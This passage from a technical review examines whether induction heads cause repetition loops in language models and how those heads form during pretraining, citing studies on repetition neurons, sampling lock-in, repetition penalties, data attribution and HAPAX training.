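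Shuxun Wang withdrew the paper from the preprint server arXiv in December 2025 with the comment "Need to be refined". The comment doesn't identify an error, so the withdrawal alone doesn't refute the theory. But given these problems and the lack of a corrected version, dominance by induction heads is best treated as a hypothesis. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still presented it as an explanation of loops three months after the withdrawal.

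### Loops that start without a repeated prompt

The same survey describes a second kind of loop, which appears very early in training and has no dedicated circuit. The evidence comes from experiments that compared Pythia models in a natural condition, where they continued ordinary text and sometimes began to loop, with a prompted condition, where the context already contained repeated text for them to copy.

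All the prompted contexts led to loops. Ordinary text did so 98.9% of the time in Pythia-70M, 82.5% in Pythia-1.4B and 83.1% in Pythia-6.9B. The two kinds of loop look the same on the page, but they differed in several ways in Pythia-1.4B:

| | Natural loops | Prompted loops |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the repeated tokens | high from the first cycles | low at first, rising around the second cycle |
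| Heads involved | many, across the network | a few, which specialise during training |
| Effect of more random sampling | often still loops, but on different text | tends to keep the same text |

The rise around the second cycle is expected if induction heads are responsible, since they need an earlier copy to match. In natural loops, the model was already confident before there was much to match. Its attention during these loops fell heavily on tokens with little information, such as line breaks. The researchers inferred that the model falls back on repetition when it can't find anything useful in the context.

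The attention pattern alone does not establish that the line breaks contributed to the loop, because the heads may have attended to them by default while moving little information from them. Value-weighted attention, which scales each attention weight by the size of the token's value vector, would show whether they contributed.

The two conditions also became more alike as the loops continued, and confidence was high in both. A natural loop could therefore begin without induction heads and come to depend on them after a few copies. In Pythia-70M, the conditions differed little even at the start, because the same two heads were prominent in both. In prompted loops, some heads increasingly opposed the repetition, as copy-suppression heads would.

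### Removing induction heads as a loop begins

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* tests more directly whether unprompted loops need induction heads. The researchers took 100 texts in which a model had fallen into a loop while always choosing the most likely token. They generated the texts again, but removed heads starting at the point where the repetition began.

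In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores sharply reduced the number of repetitive texts. This suggests that induction heads help sustain loops that start on their own. But removing random heads also reduced repetition somewhat, and removing more than 3% of the induction heads made it rise again.

In GPT-2 small, removing several induction heads together *increased* local repetition. Without these heads, a model may lose information from earlier in the context and repeat what it has just written instead. The rebound in Llama could have a similar cause, though Llama also produced broken text in other tests when several induction heads were removed. These results suggest that induction heads are not the only cause of loops.

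### Neurons that become active during repetition

Hiraoka and Inui looked for the cause in MLP layers instead. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters, and defined the start of the loop as the point where the cycle appears for the second time. For each neuron $n$, they calculated

$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n - a_n$

where $\bar{a}_n$ is its average activation over the 30 tokens after the loop starts and $a_n$ is its average over the 30 tokens before. If a neuron averages 0.2 before and 1.1 after, its score is 0.9. The neurons with the highest scores are "repetition neurons". Their activation keeps rising as the loop continues.

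Setting these neurons to zero from the start of the loop cut the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, with little increase in perplexity.

Hiraoka and Inui also added 1.0 to the neurons' activations in texts that did not loop, which made many of those texts start looping. In a typical example from Gemma-2B, the model finished its current sentence before copying text from before the intervention. The neurons seem to encourage copying without determining which text to copy. Induction heads could determine that, but the experiment did not test whether they do.

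### Whether the neurons depend on induction heads

The induction heads are in layers where they could influence the repetition neurons. In all four models, the last layer contains the most repetition neurons, and there is a smaller peak in the middle layers. Induction heads in Gemma-2B are most common in layer 14 of 18, so they could influence neurons in layer 18. In Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B, the peaks for heads and neurons do not line up well, but this isn't evidence against a connection, because a head's output can affect neurons in any later layer.

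*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* divides the neurons by depth and measures what each group is worth to few-shot learning. The measure is recall, the share of sequences with a pattern that the model labels correctly after ten examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Components removed | Effect on loops | Fall in recall, in percentage points |
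|---|---|---|
| 250 neurons around the middle layers | fewer | 1.5 to 7 |
| 250 neurons in the last fifth of the layers | up to 40% fewer | 38 to 68 |
| Top 3% of induction heads | sharply fewer | 53 to 77 |

Removing the middle-layer neurons offers the best trade-off. It changed translation quality by less than one point on the 0-to-100 BLEU scale, while removing the late neurons lowered it by 4 to 12 points. Removing induction heads to stop loops seems to be a poor trade-off.

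When the researchers removed both the induction heads and the late neurons, recall fell by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks. They conclude that the heads detect repetition and then activate the neurons, which enforce it.

This experiment does not establish that order. If the neurons only passed on a signal from the induction heads, removing the heads would deactivate them, and also removing the neurons would make little difference. The extra damage suggests that the neurons also receive information from elsewhere, or that each group contributes partly on its own. A direct test would remove the induction heads during a loop and measure whether the neurons' activations fall, as researchers have done for entropy neurons in GPT-2 small.

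### Repetition features

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, searched for the cause with sparse autoencoders in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their procedure was:

1. Give the model prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack".
2. Find the layers that contribute most to the difference between the logits of "Jack" and an alternative, such as "Jackson".
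3. In the top two layers, strengthen each autoencoder feature to 1.5 to 2 times its normal activation and let the model generate text.
4. Keep the features that push the text's repetition score above a threshold.

The score depends on how often single tokens recur. Yao and colleagues chose it because it separated normal text from artificially repeated text better than the alternatives they tried. The features they found were mostly in the middle and final layers, which resembles the distribution of repetition neurons. They report that switching the features off reduced repetition without harming the model's performance.

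This procedure selects features by their effect on the output, so it is better at finding components that can cause loops than at showing what normally starts one. It also doesn't show whether the features depend on induction heads. In "Jack Jack Jack", the token after an earlier "Jack" is another "Jack", so a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token would promote the same next token as an induction head. A longer cycle, such as "lamp river seven", would distinguish the two kinds of head.

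*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reduces loops by making small edits to the weights of components that it links to the repetition. Some of the loops it studies do not repeat exactly. In one type, the model continues a numbered list but gives the same answer for several entries. Literal induction could explain the copied answer, but not the new number each time.

### Training data or the trained network

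Repetition in the training data may also contribute to loops. GPT-2 models trained on more repetitive datasets produced more repetitive text. Reducing attention to repeated words during training also affected how much the models repeated, which supports a causal link. This does not rule out induction heads as a cause, because repetition in the training data also affects how those heads form.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models to see whether the data settles the matter. Each test started with two random tokens. The model repeatedly chose the most likely next token based on only the last two. Vera Zúñiga counted how many of 96 starts ended in a single token that repeated forever.

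The results differed between models trained on the same dataset, the Pile. In Pythia-160M, 43% of starts ended in a repeating token, compared with 5% in the similarly sized GPT-Neo-125M. The contrast persisted in larger versions of both. The most common final token was usually a line break in both families, but the larger GPT-Neo models generated other tokens after it, while Pythia kept repeating it.

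The training data may therefore influence which token a model drifts towards, while something else determines whether it gets stuck. That other factor could be the architecture, but it could also be the tokenizer, training schedule or data order, which also differ between the two families.

The test is probably weak evidence about the loops that induction heads would sustain. Two tokens give an induction head nothing to match unless they are identical, and when Vera Zúñiga widened the window to 16 tokens, the repeating endpoints disappeared in four of six models. The test also doesn't use ordinary generated text. It shows that models with the same data and size can behave differently, but not which components cause the difference.

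### How sampling can trap a model

A model may be able to leave a loop while the sampling method prevents it. Chen and Wang separate the question of why a loop starts from the question of whether it can stop. If $q_l$ is the probability that the sampler picks token $l$ of a cycle with $L$ tokens, the chance of completing another copy is

$Q = \prod_{l=1}^{L} q_l$

and the chance of completing several more copies is the product of their $Q$ values. Suppose that a cycle has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. The model completes the next copy about 60% of the time, but completes ten more copies only 0.6% of the time.

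Many systems use top-p sampling, which samples from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, often 0.9. In this example, the loop token passes the threshold alone, so it becomes the only candidate at every step, and the chance of completing another copy rises from 60% to 100%. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. In their tests, between 71% and 100% of the repeated texts were locked for the last ten repetitions under top-p sampling, compared with none when the model sampled from all tokens.

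Induction heads could contribute to a repetition loop by raising a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.95, and the sampler would then select that token often enough to continue the loop. The same heads might therefore be harmless under one sampling setting and keep the model in a loop under another.

Raising the temperature, which spreads probability more evenly, does not always help. If the software applies top-p first, a locked position has only one token left, and no temperature can change the outcome. If it applies temperature first, a low temperature makes locking easier. At a temperature of 0.7, a probability of 0.823 is enough to lock a position, instead of the usual 0.9.

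A loop can be almost impossible to leave even when the sampler has more than one token to choose from. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) made samplers keep at least two candidate tokens at every step. This had almost no effect at a temperature of 1, because the second candidate might have a probability of one in a million. At a temperature of 2, it cut one sampler's loop rate from 75% to 2%.

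### Penalties that oppose copying

A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. If the penalty has a fixed maximum, a model that gives the loop token a high enough probability can still lock into the loop. For example, subtracting 2 from the loop token's logit raises the locking threshold from 0.9 to about 0.985, which is still below the probabilities Chen and Wang measured after many repeats.

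DRY, a widely used sampler, penalizes the token that the induction rule would predict. It finds earlier text that matches the current text and lowers the logit of the token that came next. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match. To protect formatting, DRY doesn't extend matches across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks, so text such as JSON records contains only short matches and gets a limited penalty. All 199 loops that persisted despite DRY in Chen and Wang's free-generation tests had at most seven tokens between these characters.

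Chen and Wang added a penalty that grows with the *number* of earlier matches and ignores the breaks. In 1,800 structured texts from five models, this reduced loops from 167 to 34, and none of the remaining loops ran to the length limit. Since a sampler doesn't change the model's weights, the results show that many loops can be stopped without removing the heads or neurons that promote them.

But copying is often useful. DRY's penalty for long matches lowered accuracy on mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 points, while the new count-based penalty alone kept the default sampler's accuracy. Ordinary penalties can also distort normal phrases. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* found refusals that ended in "I cannot help with thus" at a penalty strength of 1.30.

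Stopping a loop does not necessarily make the text better. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, the DRY repetition penalty reduced the share of long texts with loops from 95–100% to 27–38% at a temperature of 1, but judged quality changed by no more than 0.2 points. If induction heads only sustain loops after a model has run out of useful things to write, weakening them could also have little effect on quality.

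### Loops in long reasoning

Models that write out long chains of reasoning can also get stuck in repetition loops. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that, in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, entropy collapsed abruptly at the start of a loop while the probability of the chosen tokens jumped. Making the sampling more random made loops less common but did not eliminate them.

Some of these loops revisit the same ideas without repeating the same words. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* describes this pattern in a reasoning model at low temperatures. With reasoning turned off, the same model did not loop at any temperature tested from 0.2 to 1.3, which suggests that the length of the text affects looping.

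Token induction heads copy exact tokens, so they can't easily explain a loop that keeps changing its wording. Concept induction heads might, since they copy meanings. Removing each type separately during such a loop would test this, using the same approach that separated verbatim copying from translation in Llama-2-7B.

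## How induction heads form and change during pretraining

Induction heads appear suddenly, early in training. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, this happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is the first 1 or 2% of training for a large model. In this window, several heads' prefix-matching scores rose sharply, and the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed neither change.

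Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change. It affects so many predictions that it appears as a small bump in the overall training loss. Before the phase change, a model's predictions largely stop improving after the first 50 tokens of a context, but once it has happened, they keep improving well past that point.

The timing is less precise for the large models than these figures suggest. The models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters have only 15 checkpoints each (14 for the largest), and the step number mostly doubles from one checkpoint to the next. One checkpoint falls at about 2.1 billion tokens, and in most of the models the next is at about 4.3 billion. If the heads formed at 2.5 billion tokens and in-context learning improved at 4 billion, the two changes would look simultaneous. A separate set of small models provides better evidence because it has a checkpoint about every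 50 million tokens. In those models, the two changes coincided at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens.

### Whether the heads cause the improvement

Even perfect timing would leave open the possibility of a common cause, such as the model learning to combine information across layers. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction no longer needs two layers. Each head's key at position $j$ becomes a mixture of the keys for the current and previous tokens:

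$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$

The model learns the number $\alpha$ for each head, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. The key now contains information about the previous token, so the head can match on that token without a previous-token head. With this modification, one-layer models went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

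A one-layer model has no layers to combine, so this is good evidence against that particular common cause. But the change could help any head that benefits from information about the previous token, not just induction heads. Olsson and colleagues tested the change only in models with one or two layers.

The phase change also occurred in small models trained only on books, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a particular dataset. It came well before a scheduled change in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, so that change can't have caused it. The learning rate is harder to rule out as a cause because, in the small models, it rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, a period that overlaps with the phase change.

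Induction heads may not remain responsible for the token-loss difference after the phase change, even though it stays steady. The loss at token 50 continues to fall during training, and cutting a further 0.4 nats from a lower starting point is probably harder, so other mechanisms may increasingly contribute. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

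### What determines the timing

The number of tokens a model needs before it forms induction heads depends on how it is trained. Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters, varying the batch size (the number of sequences in each update) and the context size. For each model, they fitted three straight segments to the prefix-matching score over training and took the end of the first, flat segment as the point of emergence. With six Pythia models added, they had 35 models, and found that

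$U = e^{13.26}\,B^{-0.37}\,C^{-0.62}$

where $U$ is the number of updates before induction heads emerge, $B$ is the batch size and $C$ is the context size in tokens. Each update processes $BC$ tokens, so the total number of tokens is

$N = UBC = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$

Doubling the batch size therefore means about 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. Doubling the context size means about 35% fewer updates and 30% more tokens. Model size had no significant effect. For Pythia, which uses batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens, for every model size.

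Predicted and observed token counts correlate at 0.986, but this slightly overstates the formula's accuracy because both counts include the factor $BC$, which is known in advance and varies enormously between models. A stricter test fits the formula on 80% of the models and predicts the number of updates for the rest. In this test, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance, which is still impressive for two variables.

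The formula is less accurate outside the settings used to fit it. Anthropic's models had contexts of 8,192 tokens and, at least early in training, about 128 sequences per update. For these settings, the formula predicts the phase change at 370 million tokens, but Olsson and colleagues saw it begin at about 1 billion tokens in small models and 2.5 billion in large ones. The slow rise in the learning rate may explain part of the delay, and so may the long context, which gives a head more positions to search. Aoyama and colleagues warn that this larger search could eventually outweigh the benefits of longer contexts.

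Model size may also affect when induction heads form in very small models. Chen and colleagues retrained small Pythia models with the standard batch and context sizes, saving checkpoints often. Prefix-matching scores rose mainly between steps 1,200 and 2,000 in Pythia-14M, but most of the rise in Pythia-160M was over by about step 800. The public Pythia checkpoints go from step 512 to 1,000 and then to 2,000, so Aoyama and colleagues could easily have missed differences of a few hundred steps between the larger models.

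Forming induction heads earlier does not always produce a better model. With a context size of 1,024 and a fixed total of 1 billion tokens, increasing the batch size from 4 to 64 made the heads form earlier and lowered the final loss. Batches larger than 64 raised the loss again, probably because the model received too few updates.

### How much repetition the data needs

Copying helps a model predict its training text only if that text contains repetition. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of 64-token passages that contained at least one repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made prefix-matching scores rise faster and higher, but did not significantly change when they started to rise.

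They then separated two properties of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence "A B C D E F A B E F", four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

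Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on text generated from the word-pair statistics of web pages, each with a different combination of frequency and reliability. By their fitted formula, the best head reaches a prefix-matching score of 0.5 when

$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$

Induction heads need a reliability of about 0.20 to form when half of all tokens are repeats, and about 0.37 when only a tenth are. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency, and at a reliability of 0.1 no induction heads formed, however often tokens repeated.

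These thresholds do not seem to apply directly to natural text. In 64-token passages of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. The formula requires a reliability of about 0.30 at that frequency, yet models trained on this text with 64-token contexts did form induction heads. This is probably because repetition is spread evenly through the generated text but concentrated in certain passages of real text, such as lists and code. A few very repetitive passages may be enough for induction heads to form, even when the average is low.

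Other properties of the data matter mainly near the threshold. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when the data had two features of natural language: a few very common tokens with many rare ones, and categories of tokens that behave alike. When neighbouring tokens in the underlying data were independent but repetition was very high, models learned to continue repeated sequences without any head scoring well on prefix matching. This result remains unexplained, though the models may have found another way to copy.

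Repeating the same documents during training can damage induction heads, an effect very different from that of repetition within a context. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up about 10% of all training tokens. A model with 800 million parameters then performed only as well as one half its size, and its copying and induction heads were disproportionately damaged. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorizing the repeated data takes up much of the model's capacity and pushes it away from more general solutions.

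### Tracing induction heads to training examples

Chen and colleagues developed mechanistic data attribution to find the particular texts that help an induction head form, which statistics about repetition do not identify. The method estimates how giving a training example slightly more weight would change one head's behaviour.

If an example $z$ receives a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the model's weights shift by approximately $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the example, and $H$ is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. If $f$ measures how well the head performs induction, the effect of the example per unit of extra weight is

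$I(z) = -\nabla f^T\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$

An example has a positive score if learning from it would improve the head. Chen and colleagues calculate these quantities only for the head's own weights, using an approximation to $H$. This makes the method practical to compute, but it leaves out indirect effects, such as when an example improves the induction head by strengthening the previous-token head it relies on.

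Researchers scored about a million of Pythia-14M's training examples for one induction head, then retrained the model with the 100,000 highest-scoring examples either ignored or duplicated. Ignoring them delayed the head's formation, while duplicating them accelerated it. Doing the same with random examples had little effect. The results were similar in three other models with up to 160 million parameters, and for previous-token heads.

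The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Many were highly repetitive, including XML settings files, LaTeX, source code and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Examples chosen for one induction head also helped the other induction heads, with roughly ten times as much influence on them as on most non-induction heads.

Models trained without the top examples eventually reached similar prefix-matching scores, and the scores continued to rise even when 95% of the examples in part of the critical period were left out of training. High-scoring examples were also spread evenly through training, with no surge just before the phase change. Repetitive text therefore seems to speed up a process that would also happen with ordinary text.

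### Matching alone or matching and copying

The choice of $f$ determines which examples the method finds. The main version measures how much the full head's output directly raises the logit of the correct next token on repeated random tokens, so it depends on both the QK and OV circuits. Chen and colleagues compared it with a QK-only version based on the prefix-matching score.

Duplicating the examples chosen by the QK-only version promoted induction less than duplicating those chosen by the full-head version. This makes sense because better matching reduces the loss only if the head also writes useful information from the position it finds. The QK and OV circuits probably need to develop together, so examples that strengthen only one may contribute less.

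The full-head version captures something beyond the amount of short-range repetition in text, though it is unclear what. Chen and colleagues tested whether repetition alone could explain its results by adding examples with the same repeated two- and three-token phrases, similar unpredictability and similar sources, but without selecting them by influence. These examples also worked less well.

The patterns transferred between models. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in Pythia-14M's top examples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text to the training data raised induction scores by 10 to 16% in all four models. It raised Pythia-160M's score from 0.508 to 0.558, while text based on that model's own top examples raised it to 0.521.

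They also traced induction heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The top examples for these models included looser patterns, such as lists of months with figures. But they did not retrain these models, so the causal evidence only covers models with up to 160 million parameters.

Chen and colleagues also report that the same interventions changed in-context learning, and they present this as causal evidence that induction heads support it. They measured in-context learning with a version of the token-loss difference, which is very sensitive to copying. Training on more repetitive text could also improve other components that use repetition. The result supports a link between induction heads and copying, but it provides little evidence about whether a model needs them to learn a task from examples.

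### Heads that change roles

A head that performs induction early in training may stop doing so before training ends. In a standard 1-billion-parameter model trained by Şahin and colleagues, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point, but many of their scores peaked early and then declined.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found this kind of turnover in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which they tracked over 300 billion tokens of training. Individual heads gained and lost roles such as induction, but the models' overall algorithms for the tasks studied stayed much the same. A list of induction heads from one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for another, even if the model copies equally well at both.

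Some heads that stop scoring highly on prefix matching take on a related role. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads in Pythia had high prefix-matching scores earlier in training, and that these scores fell as the heads became better at carrying information about the task. They saw no heads change in the opposite direction. Similarly, some concept induction heads in OLMo-2 seem to have started out copying tokens.

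Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more powerful function-vector mechanism. The one-way pattern fits this idea, but it does not show that a head must pass through an induction stage. The fall in scores is also ambiguous, because a head that learns to match on more abstract information could score lower on random tokens while still matching earlier examples in ordinary prompts.

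### Training a model not to copy

Şahin and colleagues tested whether abstract in-context learning depends on the phase change by training a model with little incentive to copy. Their method, HAPAX, omits from the training loss any token that completes a pair that already appeared in the context. In "Mr Dursley ... Mr Dursley", the model still reads the second "Dursley", but its prediction of that token does not count toward the loss. They trained the HAPAX model and an ordinary model, each with 1 billion parameters, on the same data with the standard Pythia settings.

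HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also penalizes predictions copied from an exact earlier match. These predictions are always wrong at the positions that still count toward the loss, because the correct token there has never followed the current token earlier in the context.

By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Learning from fewer tokens alone does not explain this difference. After 5,000 steps, a third model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. HAPAX's accuracy was thus 86% lower than the ordinary model's at that point, which suggests that HAPAX later recovered some ability to copy.

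Only one head in the HAPAX model exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8, and it developed gradually over about 1,800 steps. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two in the ordinary model. One would expect this when training penalizes copying.

Some prefix matching may survive because previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as combining the parts of a word. Şahin and colleagues took the ordinary model's layer 4 output at step 5,000, when that layer contained previous-token heads, and inserted it into the same model before any training. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the strongest prefix matchers at the end of training. Random starting weights may therefore give certain heads a slight advantage once previous-token information becomes available.

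### Whether abstract in-context learning survives

Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 tasks, such as translating a word or naming a capital, with five examples in the prompt. The correct answer usually doesn't appear in the examples, but it often does by chance in tasks with only a few possible answers, so they ran a second test that excluded examples with the correct answer. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

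| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, sequences and word length (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering sentences (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
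| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The overall averages suggest that HAPAX preserves abstract in-context learning and may even improve it, but the second test favours HAPAX on tasks with few possible answers. In sentiment classification, excluding the correct label means that all five examples have the wrong label, so a model that tends to copy labels will do very badly and one trained not to copy has an advantage. The ordinary model's accuracy on this task fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, while HAPAX's rose from 17.4% to 36.8%.

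Translation and the tasks on word forms and meanings give a fairer comparison, because excluding the answer hardly changes either model's results. HAPAX did better on both. This is good evidence that a model can learn such tasks from examples without the usual phase change, although the ability is very limited at this scale, with an accuracy of 6% on translation. Şahin and colleagues found similar trends with other random seeds and in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

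The HAPAX model does worse than the ordinary model on tasks that require copying from the prompt. When asked to choose the first of five words, it was right 17.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary model.

The same distinction appears in the token-loss difference, which jumped in the ordinary model but worsened during training in the HAPAX model. When Şahin and colleagues measured it only at positions where copying an earlier continuation would give the wrong answer, the jump disappeared and the two models did not differ significantly. The abrupt rise that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore probably reflects mostly copying.

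Function-vector heads and concept induction heads still developed in the HAPAX model, and the function-vector heads still mattered for abstract tasks. Most of these heads therefore probably do not need a strong induction stage to form, even if many pass through one in ordinary training. HAPAX reduces prefix matching but does not eliminate it, so weaker prefix matching could still help them form.
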